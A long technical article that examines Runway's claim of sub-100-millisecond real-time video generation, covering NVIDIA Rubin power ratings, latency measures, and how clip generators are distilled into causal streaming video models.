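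The 500-watt increase is therefore a change to Rubin's own specification, not the difference in power between Rubin and Blackwell or Hopper. NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so a 2.3 kW Rubin GPU would be rated 1,600 watts higher. Rubin's dense FP8 arithmetic is 8.8 times as fast as the H100's, but only about 2.7 times as fast per watt of rated power.

Tom's Hardware called its source unofficial and asked NVIDIA to verify the claim. It saw indirect support in a SemiAnalysis report that NVIDIA had raised Rubin's memory speed to 22.2 TB/s, since faster memory can need more power. That support is weaker now that NVIDIA has settled on 19.2 TB/s.

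Other reports add little confirmation. TweakTown's *AMD's next-gen Instinct MI450X 'forced' NVIDIA to increase TGP, memory bandwidth* also gives 2,300 watts and points to competition with AMD. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin AI GPUs not delayed* gives 1,800 watts and describes an earlier rumour that NVIDIA was delaying the chip to redesign it for 2,000 watts. An NVIDIA spokesperson denied the delay, but the denial does not establish which power rating NVIDIA eventually chose.

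NVIDIA's specification table for the rack lists no power rating for a single GPU, but its documentation for data-centre operators lists 227 kW for the whole rack at the highest power setting. At 2.3 kW each, the 72 GPUs would use 165.6 kW of this, or 73%. The remaining 61.4 kW would have to cover the CPUs, the NVLink switches, the network cards and losses in the power supply.

At 1.8 kW each, the GPUs would account for only 129.6 kW and leave 97.4 kW for everything else, which seems a lot. The official rack figure therefore fits a GPU rating of 2.3 kW better, but it doesn't confirm that rating, because NVIDIA's documentation doesn't break the total down by component.

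### What a power rating measures

The 2.3 kW and 227 kW figures are thermal design power (TDP), the level engineers use to plan the power supply and cooling for a chip or rack. NVIDIA warns that TDP "is not a prediction of observed workload power". A GPU draws less power when it is waiting for data or for the next request, and its power use also depends on which parts of the chip a program keeps busy.

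The power an H100 draws varies widely with its workload. For some tests, NVIDIA lists both the speed and the speed per watt, and dividing the first by the second gives the power. An H100 drew about 693 watts, almost its full rating, while classifying images in batches of 2,048, but only about 324 watts while running part of a self-driving car model on one input at a time. A real-time video model that serves one viewer also works at batch size one, but it does far more arithmetic per input than the driving model, so it could still come close to the GPU's power limit.

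Operators can also set the GPU's power limit. NVIDIA calls the highest setting MaxP and recommends it when maximum throughput matters and the site has enough power. MaxQ caps the GPU at a lower level, where it does the most work per watt. The 227 kW rating applies to a rack at MaxP. Tom's Hardware doesn't specify a setting for the 2.3 kW figure. The 1.8 kW and 2.3 kW figures may be the MaxQ and MaxP levels of the same chip, and some reports may have mistaken the two settings for an old and a new rating.

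GPUs rarely all need their maximum power at once, so NVIDIA offers a system called MaxLPS that moves unused power between racks. NVIDIA expects a 100-megawatt site using MaxLPS to hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kW per GPU, including its share of the power for CPUs, networking and cooling.

If every GPU in such a site drew 2.3 kW, the GPUs alone would use 92 megawatts, leaving only 200 watts per GPU for everything else. The other components in a rack at MaxP would need about 850 watts per GPU, even before counting the power to cool the building. If the 2.3 kW figure is correct, NVIDIA must therefore expect the average GPU to draw well below it.

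### The energy in a minute of video

In real-time generation, a minute of video takes a minute to make. One GPU running at 2.3 kW for that minute would use about 38 watt-hours, enough to charge a phone two or three times. A rack running at 227 kW would use about 3.8 kilowatt-hours, roughly 100 times as much.

Both are upper estimates because they assume the hardware runs at its full rating throughout. They leave out building cooling, and the single-GPU figure also leaves out the CPUs, switches and other parts of the rack. Adding an equal share of those parts would raise that figure from 38 to about 53 watt-hours.

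Runway's demonstration could have used almost any amount of energy in this range, or even less, because Runway has not disclosed the number of GPUs, their power setting or how busy they were. Four GPUs, as in a session of Runway Characters, would use up to 153 watt-hours per minute at 2.3 kW each. If several people could have used the same GPUs at once, the energy per viewer would be lower.

The demonstration hardware may also have had different power limits from the ones NVIDIA later specified, because Runway gave the demonstration months before racks reached customers. Calculating the actual power used per video stream would require a power reading from the GPUs and the rest of the rack during the demonstration, and the number of streams they were generating.

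## Time to first frame and real-time generation

Runway published only one timing for the model it showed in March, a first frame in under 100 milliseconds. A video model can produce its first frame quickly and still be slow in other respects.

Time to first frame is the delay between a request and the first generated frame. The sustained frame rate is the number of frames per second a model keeps producing once it has started. Response time is the delay between a new instruction and the first frame that shows its effect. Total time is the delay between a request and the last frame of the clip.

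An ordinary clip generator delivers all its frames at once. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of 30.4 seconds per clip for the smaller version of Alibaba's Wan 2.1 on a B200 GPU. A streaming model's total time is roughly its first-frame delay plus the number of remaining frames divided by its frame rate. If it runs exactly at playback speed, a ten-second video takes a little over ten seconds. A very fast clip generator might finish sooner, but the viewer would still wait longer for the first frame.

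### What makes up the first-frame delay

A streaming model generates video in chunks, short groups of frames that it denoises together. The wait for the first frame is the sum of five parts:

first-frame delay = network + text encoding + denoising of the first chunk + decoding + display

The network part covers sending the request to the server and the compressed video back. Text encoding turns the prompt into numbers the model can use.

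The delay before the first frame depends heavily on chunk length, the number of frames the model processes at once. *StreamDiffusionV2* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a model with 1.3 billion parameters would need 5.31 seconds on an H100 to deliver its first frame with an 81-frame chunk, and the paper's measurements were close to that. The estimated delay is proportional to chunk length, so a four-frame chunk would take about 0.26 seconds. The real saving is smaller, because with such short chunks the GPU spends more of its time moving data than calculating.

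Decoding can take longer than denoising. Chou and colleagues timed Causal Forcing++, the fastest comparable streaming model they knew of, at 272 milliseconds for four frames of 832 × 480 video on a B200. The two denoising passes took about 83 milliseconds in total, a third pass that updates the model's stored data about earlier frames took 42, and decoding took 147. A measurement that excluded decoding would therefore cover less than half of the delay.

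Some published first-frame delays, including those in *minWM* (2026), leave out the decoder's time. The paper reports that its streaming models reach a first frame 224 and 237 times as fast as the clip generators they came from. These ratios are so large partly because they compare the time for a first frame with the time for a whole clip.

The delay also depends on resolution. Chou and colleagues replaced the slow decoder and sped up the other stages, which cut the delay to 36 milliseconds at 832 × 480. At 1280 × 720, the same model on the same GPU took 127 milliseconds.

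### Keeping up with playback

A model generates in real time if it finishes each chunk before the viewer has watched the previous one:

chunk time ≤ frames per chunk ÷ frame rate

To keep up with playback at 24 frames per second, a model has to generate every four frames within 4 ÷ 24 seconds, or 166.7 milliseconds. If one GPU denoises while another decodes, each stage has to meet this limit, but their combined time can exceed it.

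Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation*, came in just under the limit. Their model, developed at ByteDance, has 8 billion parameters and generates four frames in a single denoising pass. They compared it with three other streaming models:

| Model | GPUs | Resolution | Denoising steps | Delay | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
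| Lin and colleagues' model | 1 H100 | 736 × 416 | 1 | 0.16 s | 24.8 |
| CausVid | 1 H100 | 640 × 352 | 4 | 1.30 s | 9.4 |
| Lin and colleagues' model | 8 H100s | 1280 × 720 | 1 | 0.17 s | 24.2 |
| MAGI-1 | 8 H100s | 736 × 416 | 8 | 7.00 s | 3.43 |
| SkyReels-V2 | 8 H100s | 960 × 544 | 60 | 4.50 s | 0.89 |

The ByteDance model's delay and frame rate express the same measurement. Four frames at 24.8 frames per second take 161 milliseconds, which rounds to the reported 0.16 seconds, so the delay includes no time for network transmission or display. The model has only about 5 milliseconds to spare per chunk at the lower resolution and between 1 and 2 milliseconds at the higher one.

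CausVid generates 9.4 frames per second, too slow for playback at 24 frames per second or even at the 12 frames per second of its training video. At that rate, a 16-frame chunk takes 1.7 seconds, longer than the 1.3 seconds given for the first chunk. Either later chunks took longer than the first, or CausVid's developers measured the two figures differently. CausVid is also smaller than the ByteDance model and ran at a lower resolution, so the comparison, if anything, favors CausVid.

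Video can freeze even when the average frame rate is sufficient. Xia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Resource Management and Quality Control for Streaming Video Generation*, track what they call playout slack, the amount of finished video that the viewer has not yet watched. When the slack runs out, the picture freezes. In one of their tests, several streams shared a group of GPUs whose average output matched the playback rate, but some streams still froze because others had received more computing time than they needed.

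Their own system gives more computing power to streams that are about to freeze and temporarily lowers the quality of their chunks, for instance by using fewer denoising steps. A provider can therefore maintain the frame rate by lowering picture quality, so a frame rate means little without a quality measurement from the same run. Runway wrote in September that its real-time models must keep up with playback on hardware that several sessions share, so it faces the same problem, although a stage demonstration for one user would avoid it.

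### Fast starts, late starts and distant viewers

Causal Forcing++ starts quickly but generates video too slowly for continuous playback at 24 frames per second. It takes 272 milliseconds to generate each chunk, or 14.7 frames per second. At 24 frames per second, each chunk would play for 167 milliseconds and the picture would then freeze for 105. To play ten seconds without a freeze, the player would have to delay playback by about six and a half seconds, losing the quick start.

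A system that spreads its work over a long pipeline can generate video faster than real time and still be slow to deliver the first frame. In *Wave Forcing*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 134.8 frames per second on eight H200 GPUs, more than five times what 24-frame video needs. They gave each denoising step its own GPU, so the system works on several chunks at once, but the first chunk still has to pass through every stage. The stage times they report add up to roughly half a second before that chunk is ready, while later frames follow every 7 milliseconds on average. Jin and colleagues caution that high throughput does not establish a short delay between input and visible output.

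A system built for modest hardware can also respond late. *ABot-World-0* (2026) describes a simulated world that runs at 1280 × 720 and up to 16 frames per second on one desktop GPU. The first frame that reflects a user's action appears 1.2 seconds later, so someone steering through this world would tend to overshoot turns even though the motion looks fluid.

For a distant viewer, the network can add more delay than the model. *Wan-Streamer v0.2* (2026) describes a system for live conversation that takes about 200 milliseconds on the server and generates 640 × 368 video at 25 frames per second. An assumed 350 milliseconds for the network in both directions brings the total to about 550, and doubling the model's speed would only reduce that to about 450. A viewer near the data centre could have a much shorter network delay. The server time is counted only after 160 milliseconds of the user's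 speech and video have arrived, so a response to something the user did at the start of that interval takes another 160 milliseconds.

### Responding to a new instruction

Frame rate is an even worse guide to response time than to time to first frame. Chou and colleagues give the example of a model that makes 30 frames in one batch every second. It runs at 30 frames per second, but a user who presses a key has to wait a second to see the effect. They therefore count responses per second, which is one divided by the delay in seconds, however many frames each response contains.

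A buffer of finished video makes the problem worse. It protects the viewer from freezes, but when a new instruction arrives, the buffered frames don't reflect it. The system can play them and respond late, or discard them and risk a freeze. It therefore has to trade smooth playback against quick responses, unless the model is fast enough to need hardly any buffer.

A model that generates video quickly may still be slow to follow a new prompt. *StreamAV-Bench* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems that stream video with sound, ten of which add the sound with a separate model. Half of its 320 scenarios gave the system a new prompt every 30 seconds during a three-minute video. SWIFT delivered its first chunk in about 1.5 seconds, but its successful visual changes took an average of 10.3 seconds to appear. That was the shortest time of any system, but SWIFT made only 25% of the requested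 changes. HappyOyster made the most, 52%, and took 14.5 seconds.

These times are not directly comparable with the delays that Chou and colleagues measured. These times presumably include how long a change takes to play out in the scene, such as a person crossing a room. The times also matched human judgments less closely than the benchmark's other scores did, though the correlation was still fairly strong at 0.77.

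*StreamEval* (2026) covers more models, 38 in all, in 300 scripted sessions lasting 15 seconds to five minutes. It measures picture quality, consistency and instruction following, but not frame rate or delay, although some of its tasks have deadlines. Among models that generate worlds, the best at following instructions carried out only 26% of them.

*StreamEval* also tested Runway Characters, which ranked 14th of 15 systems in spoken conversation and handled 44% of the planned turns correctly. Neither benchmark tested the March model, and a conversation system's score also depends on the language model that writes its replies, so the result is only weak evidence about Runway's video generation. It does show that a company can offer live video well before the conversation works reliably.

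### How much delay people notice

People can notice delays of about 50 to 60 milliseconds, according to three studies of pen, touch and mouse input cited by Chou and colleagues, who therefore set a target of 50 milliseconds. When they sped up LingBot, a model in which the user steers a camera, the delay after a key press fell from 842 to 52 milliseconds, and the obvious lag in the original demonstration disappeared.

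By that standard, a delay just under 100 milliseconds could still be noticeable, especially when someone drags an object or turns a camera, because the picture would visibly lag behind the hand. After a typed prompt, the response would probably seem immediate, because the user has just spent several seconds writing and has no movement on the screen to compare it with.

New Atlas compared Runway's figure with a blink, which it put at 100 to 400 milliseconds without naming a source. The comparison gives a fair idea of how short the delay is, but it's a poor test of whether anyone would notice, because a blink's length is the time an eye takes to close and reopen, not the shortest delay a person can detect. The thresholds in the three studies are about half as long as the shortest blink in that range.

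### Which frame Runway timed

"First frame" is ambiguous when a model starts from a picture. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, the user supplied the first frame and the model generated the rest. Showing that picture requires no generation, so their figure of 0.16 seconds makes sense only as the time to the first generated frames.

Runway's March model may have worked the same way. New Atlas describes a still image that turned into video, and Runway's September method gives the model an initial frame and a caption chosen by the user. Runway could have used a different method six months earlier, but together the two descriptions make it quite likely that the March model started from a supplied image.

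If so, the claim is less impressive than it sounds. A model that starts from a picture already has the person, the room and the lighting, which a model that starts from text alone has to generate before it can show anything. The first new frame after the picture may look almost identical to it, so the viewer would notice movement only a few frames later. If another AI model had made the picture from a prompt, the time from prompt to video would have to include that model's time as well.

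### What "under 100 milliseconds" leaves open

If Runway timed a newly generated frame, the figure shows that the model streams, producing a chunk much shorter than a full clip first. A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 120 frames, and generating them all within 100 milliseconds would require 1,200 frames per second, about nine times the rate that Jin and colleagues reached at a lower resolution.

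The speed is also plausible. At 1280 × 720, Lin and colleagues needed 0.17 seconds on eight H100s in 2025, and Chou and colleagues needed 0.116 seconds with a 14-billion-parameter model on eight B200s in 2026. Neither group had Rubin GPUs. If "HD" meant 1920 × 1080, Runway's result would be much more remarkable.

The frame rate remains unknown because Runway did not disclose how many frames each chunk contains. If every chunk took the full 100 milliseconds, the model would generate 10 frames per second with one frame per chunk and 40 with four. It would need at least three frames per chunk to keep up with ordinary video at 24 frames per second.

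Later chunks may not take the same time as the first, however. They save time by needing no new text encoding unless the prompt changes, but the model has to read more and more stored data about earlier frames. A first-frame figure covers only the start of the stream, when the model has the least stored data to read. Chou and colleagues found that the published delay for Self-Forcing, another streaming model, was an average that included the faster early chunks, so it was shorter than the delay a user would meet later in the video.

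The figure also doesn't measure how long the video stays good. Lin and colleagues generated a minute of continuous video, but their model produced visible faults when they extended the video to five minutes. In three-minute tests by Liu and colleagues, visual appeal declined in all 13 systems.

The largest gap is that Runway gave no figure for how long the March model took to respond to a changed prompt or how often it failed to respond. In May, Runway defined real-time video generation as live, frame-by-frame generation in response to what the user says and does. By that definition, response time matters at least as much as time to first frame.

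## How a clip generator is retrained to stream

A clip generator such as Gen-4.5 denoises all its frames together, so it can't show the first frame until the whole clip is finished. A faster chip shortens each denoising pass but doesn't remove this constraint.

Faster hardware alone could not plausibly cut the wait for a first frame to 100 milliseconds. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, timed a clip generator on an H100 at 219 seconds for a ten-second video of 640 × 352 pixels. Cutting that to 100 milliseconds would take a chip about 2,190 times as fast. Rubin's most favorable rating is 25 times the H100's, and even a speedup of that size would leave the viewer waiting almost nine seconds.

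However fast it runs, a model whose early frames depend on its later ones can't respond to a prompt that changes during the video. If a user changes the prompt five seconds in, the later frames depend on an instruction that did not exist when the video began, and the model would have needed that instruction at the start.

### Runway's method of September 2026

*Towards Instant Video Generation* describes how Runway retrains "base foundation models, such as Gen-4.5" to stream. Its engineers start with a finished clip generator and make it causal, so that each frame depends only on earlier ones. They then reduce the number of passes per frame through distillation, in which a fast student model learns to match the output of a slow teacher.

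Runway has not confirmed that it made the March model this way, and the September post doesn't mention that model. But a similar method is likely, since the March model almost certainly streamed its video and Runway's GWM-1 already worked frame by frame. Streaming models can also be made by other methods. Lin and colleagues made their one-pass model by adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to distinguish generated videos from real ones, and the generator is trained to make videos that the second network classifies as real.

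### Making the model causal

In a clip generator, attention lets every position in the latent draw on every other. Engineers can block the connections to later frames with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that specifies which frames may use which. Yin and colleagues divide the latent frames into chunks of k and let frame i use frame j only if

⌊j/k⌋ ≤ ⌊i/k⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With chunks of three and frames numbered from zero, frame 4 belongs to the second chunk, so it can use frames 0 to 5 but not frame 6 or anything after it. Frames within a chunk can still use one another in both directions. This costs no extra waiting in their system, because the decoder needs a whole chunk before it can produce any pixels.

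Runway says its own model works frame by frame but doesn't specify whether that means single video frames or latent frames, which usually cover several video frames each. In Yin and colleagues' model, five latent frames cover 16 video frames.

A model that learned to denoise with the later frames in view does badly when it suddenly loses them, so it needs more training. Runway uses teacher forcing. The model receives the true earlier frames of a real video and a noisy version of the next frame, and learns to remove the noise. For a model that uses flow matching, as Runway's do, training minimises the average of

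‖v(zᵢ, t, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, prompt) − (ε − xᵢ)‖²

Here v is the model's prediction, and zᵢ is the true frame xᵢ mixed with noise ε at level t. The only change from an ordinary clip generator is that the model predicts one frame at a time, using only clean earlier frames as context. The "teacher" in teacher forcing is the real video, which supplies the correct earlier frames, not the teacher model used later in distillation.

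Diffusion forcing, an alternative, adds a different amount of noise to each earlier frame, which gives the model some practice at working from imperfect frames. For models that still use many denoising steps, teacher forcing seems to work better. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on VBench, an automatic test of video quality and agreement with the prompt. Teacher forcing scored 83.6 against 83.0 when the model generated three latent frames at a time, and 80.3 against 77.2 when it generated one. *Causal Forcing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found teacher forcing better, and attributed this to diffusion forcing training the model on noisy earlier frames when the finished model works from clean ones.

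Runway wrote that its architecture adapts to causal generation "without losing what made it strong", but it published no scores. Yin and colleagues did measure a loss in their own model, and their results also show what distillation later recovered:

| Model | Passes | Temporal quality | Frame quality | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clip generator | 100 | 94.6 | 62.7 | 29.6 |
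| Causal version before distillation | 100 | 92.4 | 60.1 | 28.5 |
| Causal student, causal teacher | 4 | 91.9 | 61.7 | 28.2 |
| Causal student, original generator as teacher | 4 | 94.7 | 64.4 | 30.1 |

Making the model causal lowered all three scores. Yin and colleagues used diffusion forcing at this stage, so Runway may have lost less with teacher forcing.

### From 100 passes to four

The causal model can show its first chunk before it starts on the second, but each chunk still takes as many passes as the whole clip did before. Yin and colleagues' generator used 50 denoising steps with two passes each, or 100 passes in total. One pass in each step used the prompt and the other did not, and the computer then exaggerated the difference between the two predictions to make the video follow the prompt more closely. This technique, called guidance, is still common. *JetDiffusion*, a November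 2026 paper on faster video generation, uses 50 steps with guidance for its base model.

The distilled student needs four passes, while the undistilled model needs a hundred. Suppose one pass over a four-frame chunk takes 30 milliseconds. The student would then generate the chunk in 120 milliseconds, and the undistilled model would take 3 seconds. At 24 frames per second the chunk plays for 167 milliseconds, so the student would keep up with playback, but the undistilled model would be 18 times too slow.

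The old model would make large errors if it used only four steps, so the student learns to predict the clean chunk directly. After each of the first three predictions, the computer adds fresh noise, less each time, and the student predicts again. The first prediction can set the rough layout of the scene, and the later ones can add detail.

### Teacher, critic and student

Runway trains the student with distribution matching distillation. The student's videos as a whole should have the same statistics as the teacher's, with the same kinds of scenes and movements in the same proportions, but the student doesn't have to reproduce any particular video by the teacher.

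The method uses three networks. The student generates videos. The teacher, a frozen copy of a good clip generator, estimates how a noisy video would have to change to become more typical of real videos. The critic estimates how it would have to change to become more typical of the student's current videos, so engineers keep training the critic as the student changes. Yin and colleagues and Huang and colleagues updated the critic five times for every update of the student.

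Training minimises

E over t of D_KL(p_student,t ‖ p_real,t)

where p_student,t is the probability distribution of the student's videos after the computer has added noise at level t, and p_real,t is the same for real videos. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are equal and large when the student often makes videos that are very improbable among real ones. Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for video, but engineers can estimate its gradient, which shows how to change the student's weights θ:

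gradient = −E[(s_teacher(x̂_t, t) − s_critic(x̂_t, t)) · ∂x̂/∂θ]

In this formula, x̂ is a video generated by the student, and x̂_t is the same video with added noise. Each s is a score, the direction in which a video's probability rises fastest. The computer subtracts the critic's score from the teacher's and adjusts the student's weights so that its video moves in the resulting direction.

The critic's role is easier to see with single numbers instead of videos. Suppose real examples follow a bell curve centred on 10 and the student's outputs follow one centred on 7, both with a variance of 1. Each curve's score at a point x is its average minus x. If the student produces 7.5, the teacher's score is 2.5 and the critic's is −0.5, so the difference is 3 and pushes the student upwards. The difference is also 3 if the student produces 11. Once the student's average reaches 10, the two scores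 cancel and training stops changing it. Without the critic, the teacher would push every output towards exactly 10, so a student trained on videos would end up making only the single most typical one.

The method compares distributions of finished videos, so the teacher can be a clip generator that uses later frames even though the student can't. In Yin and colleagues' test, a student taught by the original generator scored higher on all three measures than one taught by a causal model, which passed its accumulating errors on to the student. Runway likewise uses a frozen teacher with access to the whole clip. The causal model from the first stage is presumably the student's starting point.

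The divergence, taken in this direction, penalises the student heavily for making implausible videos but only lightly for leaving out some plausible ones. This can reduce variety, and Yin and colleagues found that their student's videos were less varied than its teacher's.

### From true frames to the student's own

Runway distills in two phases. In the first, called off-policy, the student predicts each frame from the earlier frames of a real video. It doesn't have to generate a long sequence, so training is fast and needs little memory. Runway found this a strong starting point but got most of its gains from the second phase.

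In the first phase, the model trains on true earlier frames, but a finished streaming model must continue from frames it generated itself, including their faults. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* gives the example of a runner who looks lifelike at first but whose legs later flail. Runway contrasts this with language models, which can correct themselves partway through a text.

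A simple calculation shows how small faults can grow. Suppose every new chunk comes out one point too colourful on a 100-point scale and also inherits the previous chunk's error, multiplied by a factor a. The error after n chunks is then

eₙ = a · eₙ₋₁ + 1, starting from e₀ = 0

Thirty chunks of four frames make five seconds of video at 24 frames per second.

| Factor a | Error after 1 chunk | After 10 chunks | After 30 chunks |
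|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 (errors grow) | 1 | 12.6 | 66.4 |
| 1 (errors persist) | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.8 (errors shrink) | 1 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

All three models look equally good after one chunk, and training on true frames can measure only the quality of a single chunk. The factor a matters only once a model continues from its own output, so training that never includes this step doesn't teach the model to keep a low.

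In the second phase, called on-policy training, the student generates a video, and each frame becomes part of the input for the next. The teacher and critic then supply corrections based on the resulting video. If the student lets colours drift, the end of the video looks unrealistic, and training pushes the student to correct such errors instead of enlarging them.

Huang and colleagues measured the benefit of training on the student's own output by distilling the same model with and without it. This training raised the VBench score from 82.3 to 84.3 when the model generated three latent frames at a time, and from 78.1 to 84.3 when it generated one. The larger gain makes sense because a model that generates fewer frames at a time continues from its own output more often. If Runway's model really generates single frames, it probably needs this kind of training.

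The off-policy phase still seems worth having. When Jin and colleagues left it out of *Wave Forcing* in an ablation test, the quality score of long videos fell from 80.9 to 76.7, and a measure of their motion fell from 75 to 16. Their version of the phase used videos made by the teacher instead of real ones and did not yet make the student causal, so the result supports Runway's choice only indirectly.

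On-policy training can require a lot of compute because the student has to generate its frames in order. Huang and colleagues limited the compute by using a four-step student and calculating weight changes for only one randomly chosen denoising step in each sequence. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this stage took about an hour and a half on 64 H100s. Runway has not disclosed how much compute it would take for a model the size of Gen-4.5.

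These shortcuts limit how the student learns from its mistakes. According to *Connected Self Forcing* (2026), the usual method treats the stored history as fixed when it adjusts the student's weights. If frame 50 goes wrong because of a decision in frame 10, training can teach the student to handle frame 50 better but sends no correction back through the history to frame 10. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcuts may make it harder for the model to learn connections across long stretches of video.

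### Why the sequences start short

Runway got better results by starting on-policy training with short sequences and gradually lengthening them than by using one length throughout. An untrained student's output drifts quickly, so the end of a long sequence may no longer resemble any real video. The teacher was trained on real videos with added noise, which gives it little basis for correcting such unusual output. Its guidance points towards an ending largely unrelated to the one the student is generating, and this makes training unstable.

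Research on language models has run into the same difficulty. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the learning signal can become fragile when a student's long text drifts away from what its teacher would normally write. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) uses a schedule that raises the length H in steps:

H = min(T, H₀ + ΔH · ⌊k/Δk⌋)

where k counts the training steps so far, Δk is the number of steps between increases and T is the full length. If training began with 8 chunks, added 4 after every 500 steps and stopped at 30, the student would be generating 16 chunks at step 1,200. Runway has not published its own schedule or the longest sequence it trained on. The longest sequence would be useful to know, since streaming models tend to deteriorate once they run past the length they trained on.

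### The cache of past frames

For each position in the latent, attention calculates a key, which is used to determine how relevant that position is to others, and a value, which holds the information passed to them. In a causal model, a finished frame's keys and values never change, because later frames can't affect them. The computer can therefore calculate them once and keep them in memory, in a store called a KV cache. A clip generator can't do this, because each pass changes every frame.

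During denoising, the keys and values describe a noisy chunk, so Yin and colleagues fill the cache by running the finished chunk through the model once more and storing the resulting keys and values. A four-step student therefore makes five passes per chunk. In the earlier example with 30 milliseconds per pass, this raises the total from 120 to 150 milliseconds, leaving 17 to spare.

The cache also grows with the video. According to Runway's September account, its model keeps all generated latents in context to preserve quality. This gives the model the best chance of keeping a face or a room consistent, but it has to process more history for each new frame. World Labs, which develops models of explorable worlds, describes the same difficulty. For a place to look the same when the user returns to it, the model has to process a growing set of frames.

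Huang and colleagues instead limit the cache to a fixed number of recent frames and drop the oldest as each new one arrives. On ten-second videos, this let the model run at 16.1 frames per second, compared with 4.6 when the cache was recalculated as the window moved. At first the videos flickered badly, because the model had always had the first latent frame to refer to in training. That frame encodes a single image, while later ones encode several frames of motion. The researchers largely fixed the flicker by hiding the first chunk from the model when it generated the last chunk of each training video.

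Runway seems to use a limited cache in at least one product. *Runway Characters* (2026), a paper on the company's live conversation system, describes a cache with 5,788 slots. Each new four-frame chunk fills 757 of them. If older chunks take up the same space, the cache holds at most about 1.3 seconds of video. Keeping a minute would take about 272,500 slots, 47 times as many. A talking figure in front of a still background may need little memory, especially if the system also keeps a reference picture. A video of someone walking through a building and turning back needs much more.

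The last step, decoding, must also be causal. A decoder that used later latents to smooth the picture would have to wait for them, which would bring back some of the delay that streaming removes. Runway's video and audio decoders therefore use only the latents that have already arrived.

### CausVid, Self Forcing and their successors

Most of this method was public before Runway described it. Yin and colleagues built CausVid, which combined a causal student with a teacher that sees the whole clip. They reported that image quality held up over 30 seconds, but Huang and colleagues later found that CausVid's colours became steadily more saturated. Huang's group attributed this to training the student on noisy versions of real frames, which made the distillation match a kind of output that the model did not produce in use. Their method, Self Forcing, trains the student on frames it generates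 itself, as Runway's on-policy phase does.

Zhu and colleagues then found a weakness in how Self Forcing prepares its student. Before distribution matching, it trains the student to predict directly from a noisy frame the clean frame that the clip generator made from it. But the clip generator also used the noise in later frames, which the student doesn't receive. So the same noisy frame might lead to a ball on the left in one example and on the right in another. Training with squared error pushes the student toward the average of the two, which is blurred.

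Causal Forcing first trains a causal model by teacher forcing, then uses it as the teacher for the preparatory stage. The clip generator is the teacher for the final distribution matching. On 100 prompts with a lot of movement, the share of videos with substantial motion rose from 57% under Self Forcing to 68%. VisionReward, an automatic score that correlates with human judgments, rose by 8.7%, and the score for following instructions rose by 16.7%. Both models ran at 17 frames per second. On the standard VBench prompts, the total score rose only from 83.7 to 84.0, so the benefit is mainly in scenes with difficult motion.

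Runway's method resembles Causal Forcing in its first and last stages. It differs in the middle, where Runway describes off-policy distribution matching and doesn't mention training on recorded pairs of noisy and clean data. The averaging problem applies to such pairs, so it shouldn't affect Runway's version in the same way. Zhu and colleagues also tried going directly from a teacher-forced model to on-policy distillation. This worked much better than Self Forcing's preparation but still produced abrupt faults, which may be one reason to put an off-policy phase between the two.

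*Causal Forcing++* (2026) uses fewer computing resources in the preparatory stage. It trains the student to give consistent predictions at neighbouring noise levels, so engineers no longer need to generate and store the teacher's denoising paths beforehand. *JoyAI-Video-Edit* reduces the number of steps to two and edits 1280 × 720 video at about 30 frames per second on one B200. Editing is easier for a streaming model, however, because each new source frame gives it a reliable reference.

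### What the student loses

A streaming student can match the average scores of the clip generator it came from. CausVid's student equalled or exceeded its teacher on all three measures in the table above, and Self Forcing scored 84.31 on VBench against 84.26 for Wan 2.1, the model it started from. The second comparison makes the method look better than it should, though, because Self Forcing started from the version of Wan with 1.3 billion parameters but used the version with 14 billion, more than ten times larger, as the teacher. A company that distills its largest model has no larger teacher available.

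The averages also hide particular faults. CausVid's videos flickered more than its teacher's, even though individual frames scored higher. Zhu and colleagues compared Self Forcing, a causal student, with a four-step student that could see the whole clip. Self Forcing was clearly worse in picture quality, motion and following instructions. The comparison separates the effect of streaming from the effect of using fewer steps, and it suggests that streaming itself makes the results substantially worse, at least with Self Forcing's preparation.

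Jin and colleagues also tested 100-second videos, adding measures of how well the main subject stays in view and how far the camera drifts away from it. A long-video version of Causal Forcing had the highest quality score, 82.2, and the most motion, but it scored only 71 out of 100 for keeping the subject in view, and its camera drift was 11.1. In one example, the person had vanished after 30 seconds. The five-step version of Wave Forcing scored 97 for the subject and 0.4 for drift, with a slightly lower quality score of 81.3. Wave Forcing's developers created the two added measures, which have not been checked against human judgments, but the person's disappearance is clear without them.

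On-policy training doesn't remove every cause of decline either. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) cites studies in which colours shifted and pictures blurred even after researchers closed the gap between training and use. Huang and colleagues saw quality fall when videos ran much longer than those in training, and Zhu and colleagues expect the same of their model, which they trained on five-second videos.

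### GWM-1, Solaris and GWM Worlds 2

Runway was building streaming models on Gen-4.5 well before it explained how. GWM-1, presented in December 2025, came in three versions, for explorable worlds, conversational characters and robots. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Runway made each version by training Gen-4.5 further on specialised data but did not disclose its training methods or any performance measurements. The article gives a maximum length of two minutes at 1280 × 720 and 24 frames per second, whereas Runway advertised the explorable worlds as infinite. Runway also promised that a user who turned around would find everything still in place, which would be difficult for a model with a short cache.

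The clearest link between Gen-4.5 and the September method is Solaris, which generates a working app or website as video and responds to clicks and drags. Runway published *Introducing Solaris* (2026) on 31 August. In *Solaris*, Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues (2026) then described converting Gen-4.5 in three stages. They made it generate frames in order, distilled dozens of denoising steps into a few, and trained the fast model on its own output. The model receives the user's past mouse actions and the earlier frames, while a separate language model determines what each action should mean.

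They aimed to keep the delay below roughly half a second, which is much looser than the 100 milliseconds of the March demonstration. They also wrote that the converted model takes "orders of magnitude" less compute to run than a standard video diffusion model. Cutting the passes from 100 to four or five would account for a little over one order of magnitude, but the paper gives no figures for checking the rest.

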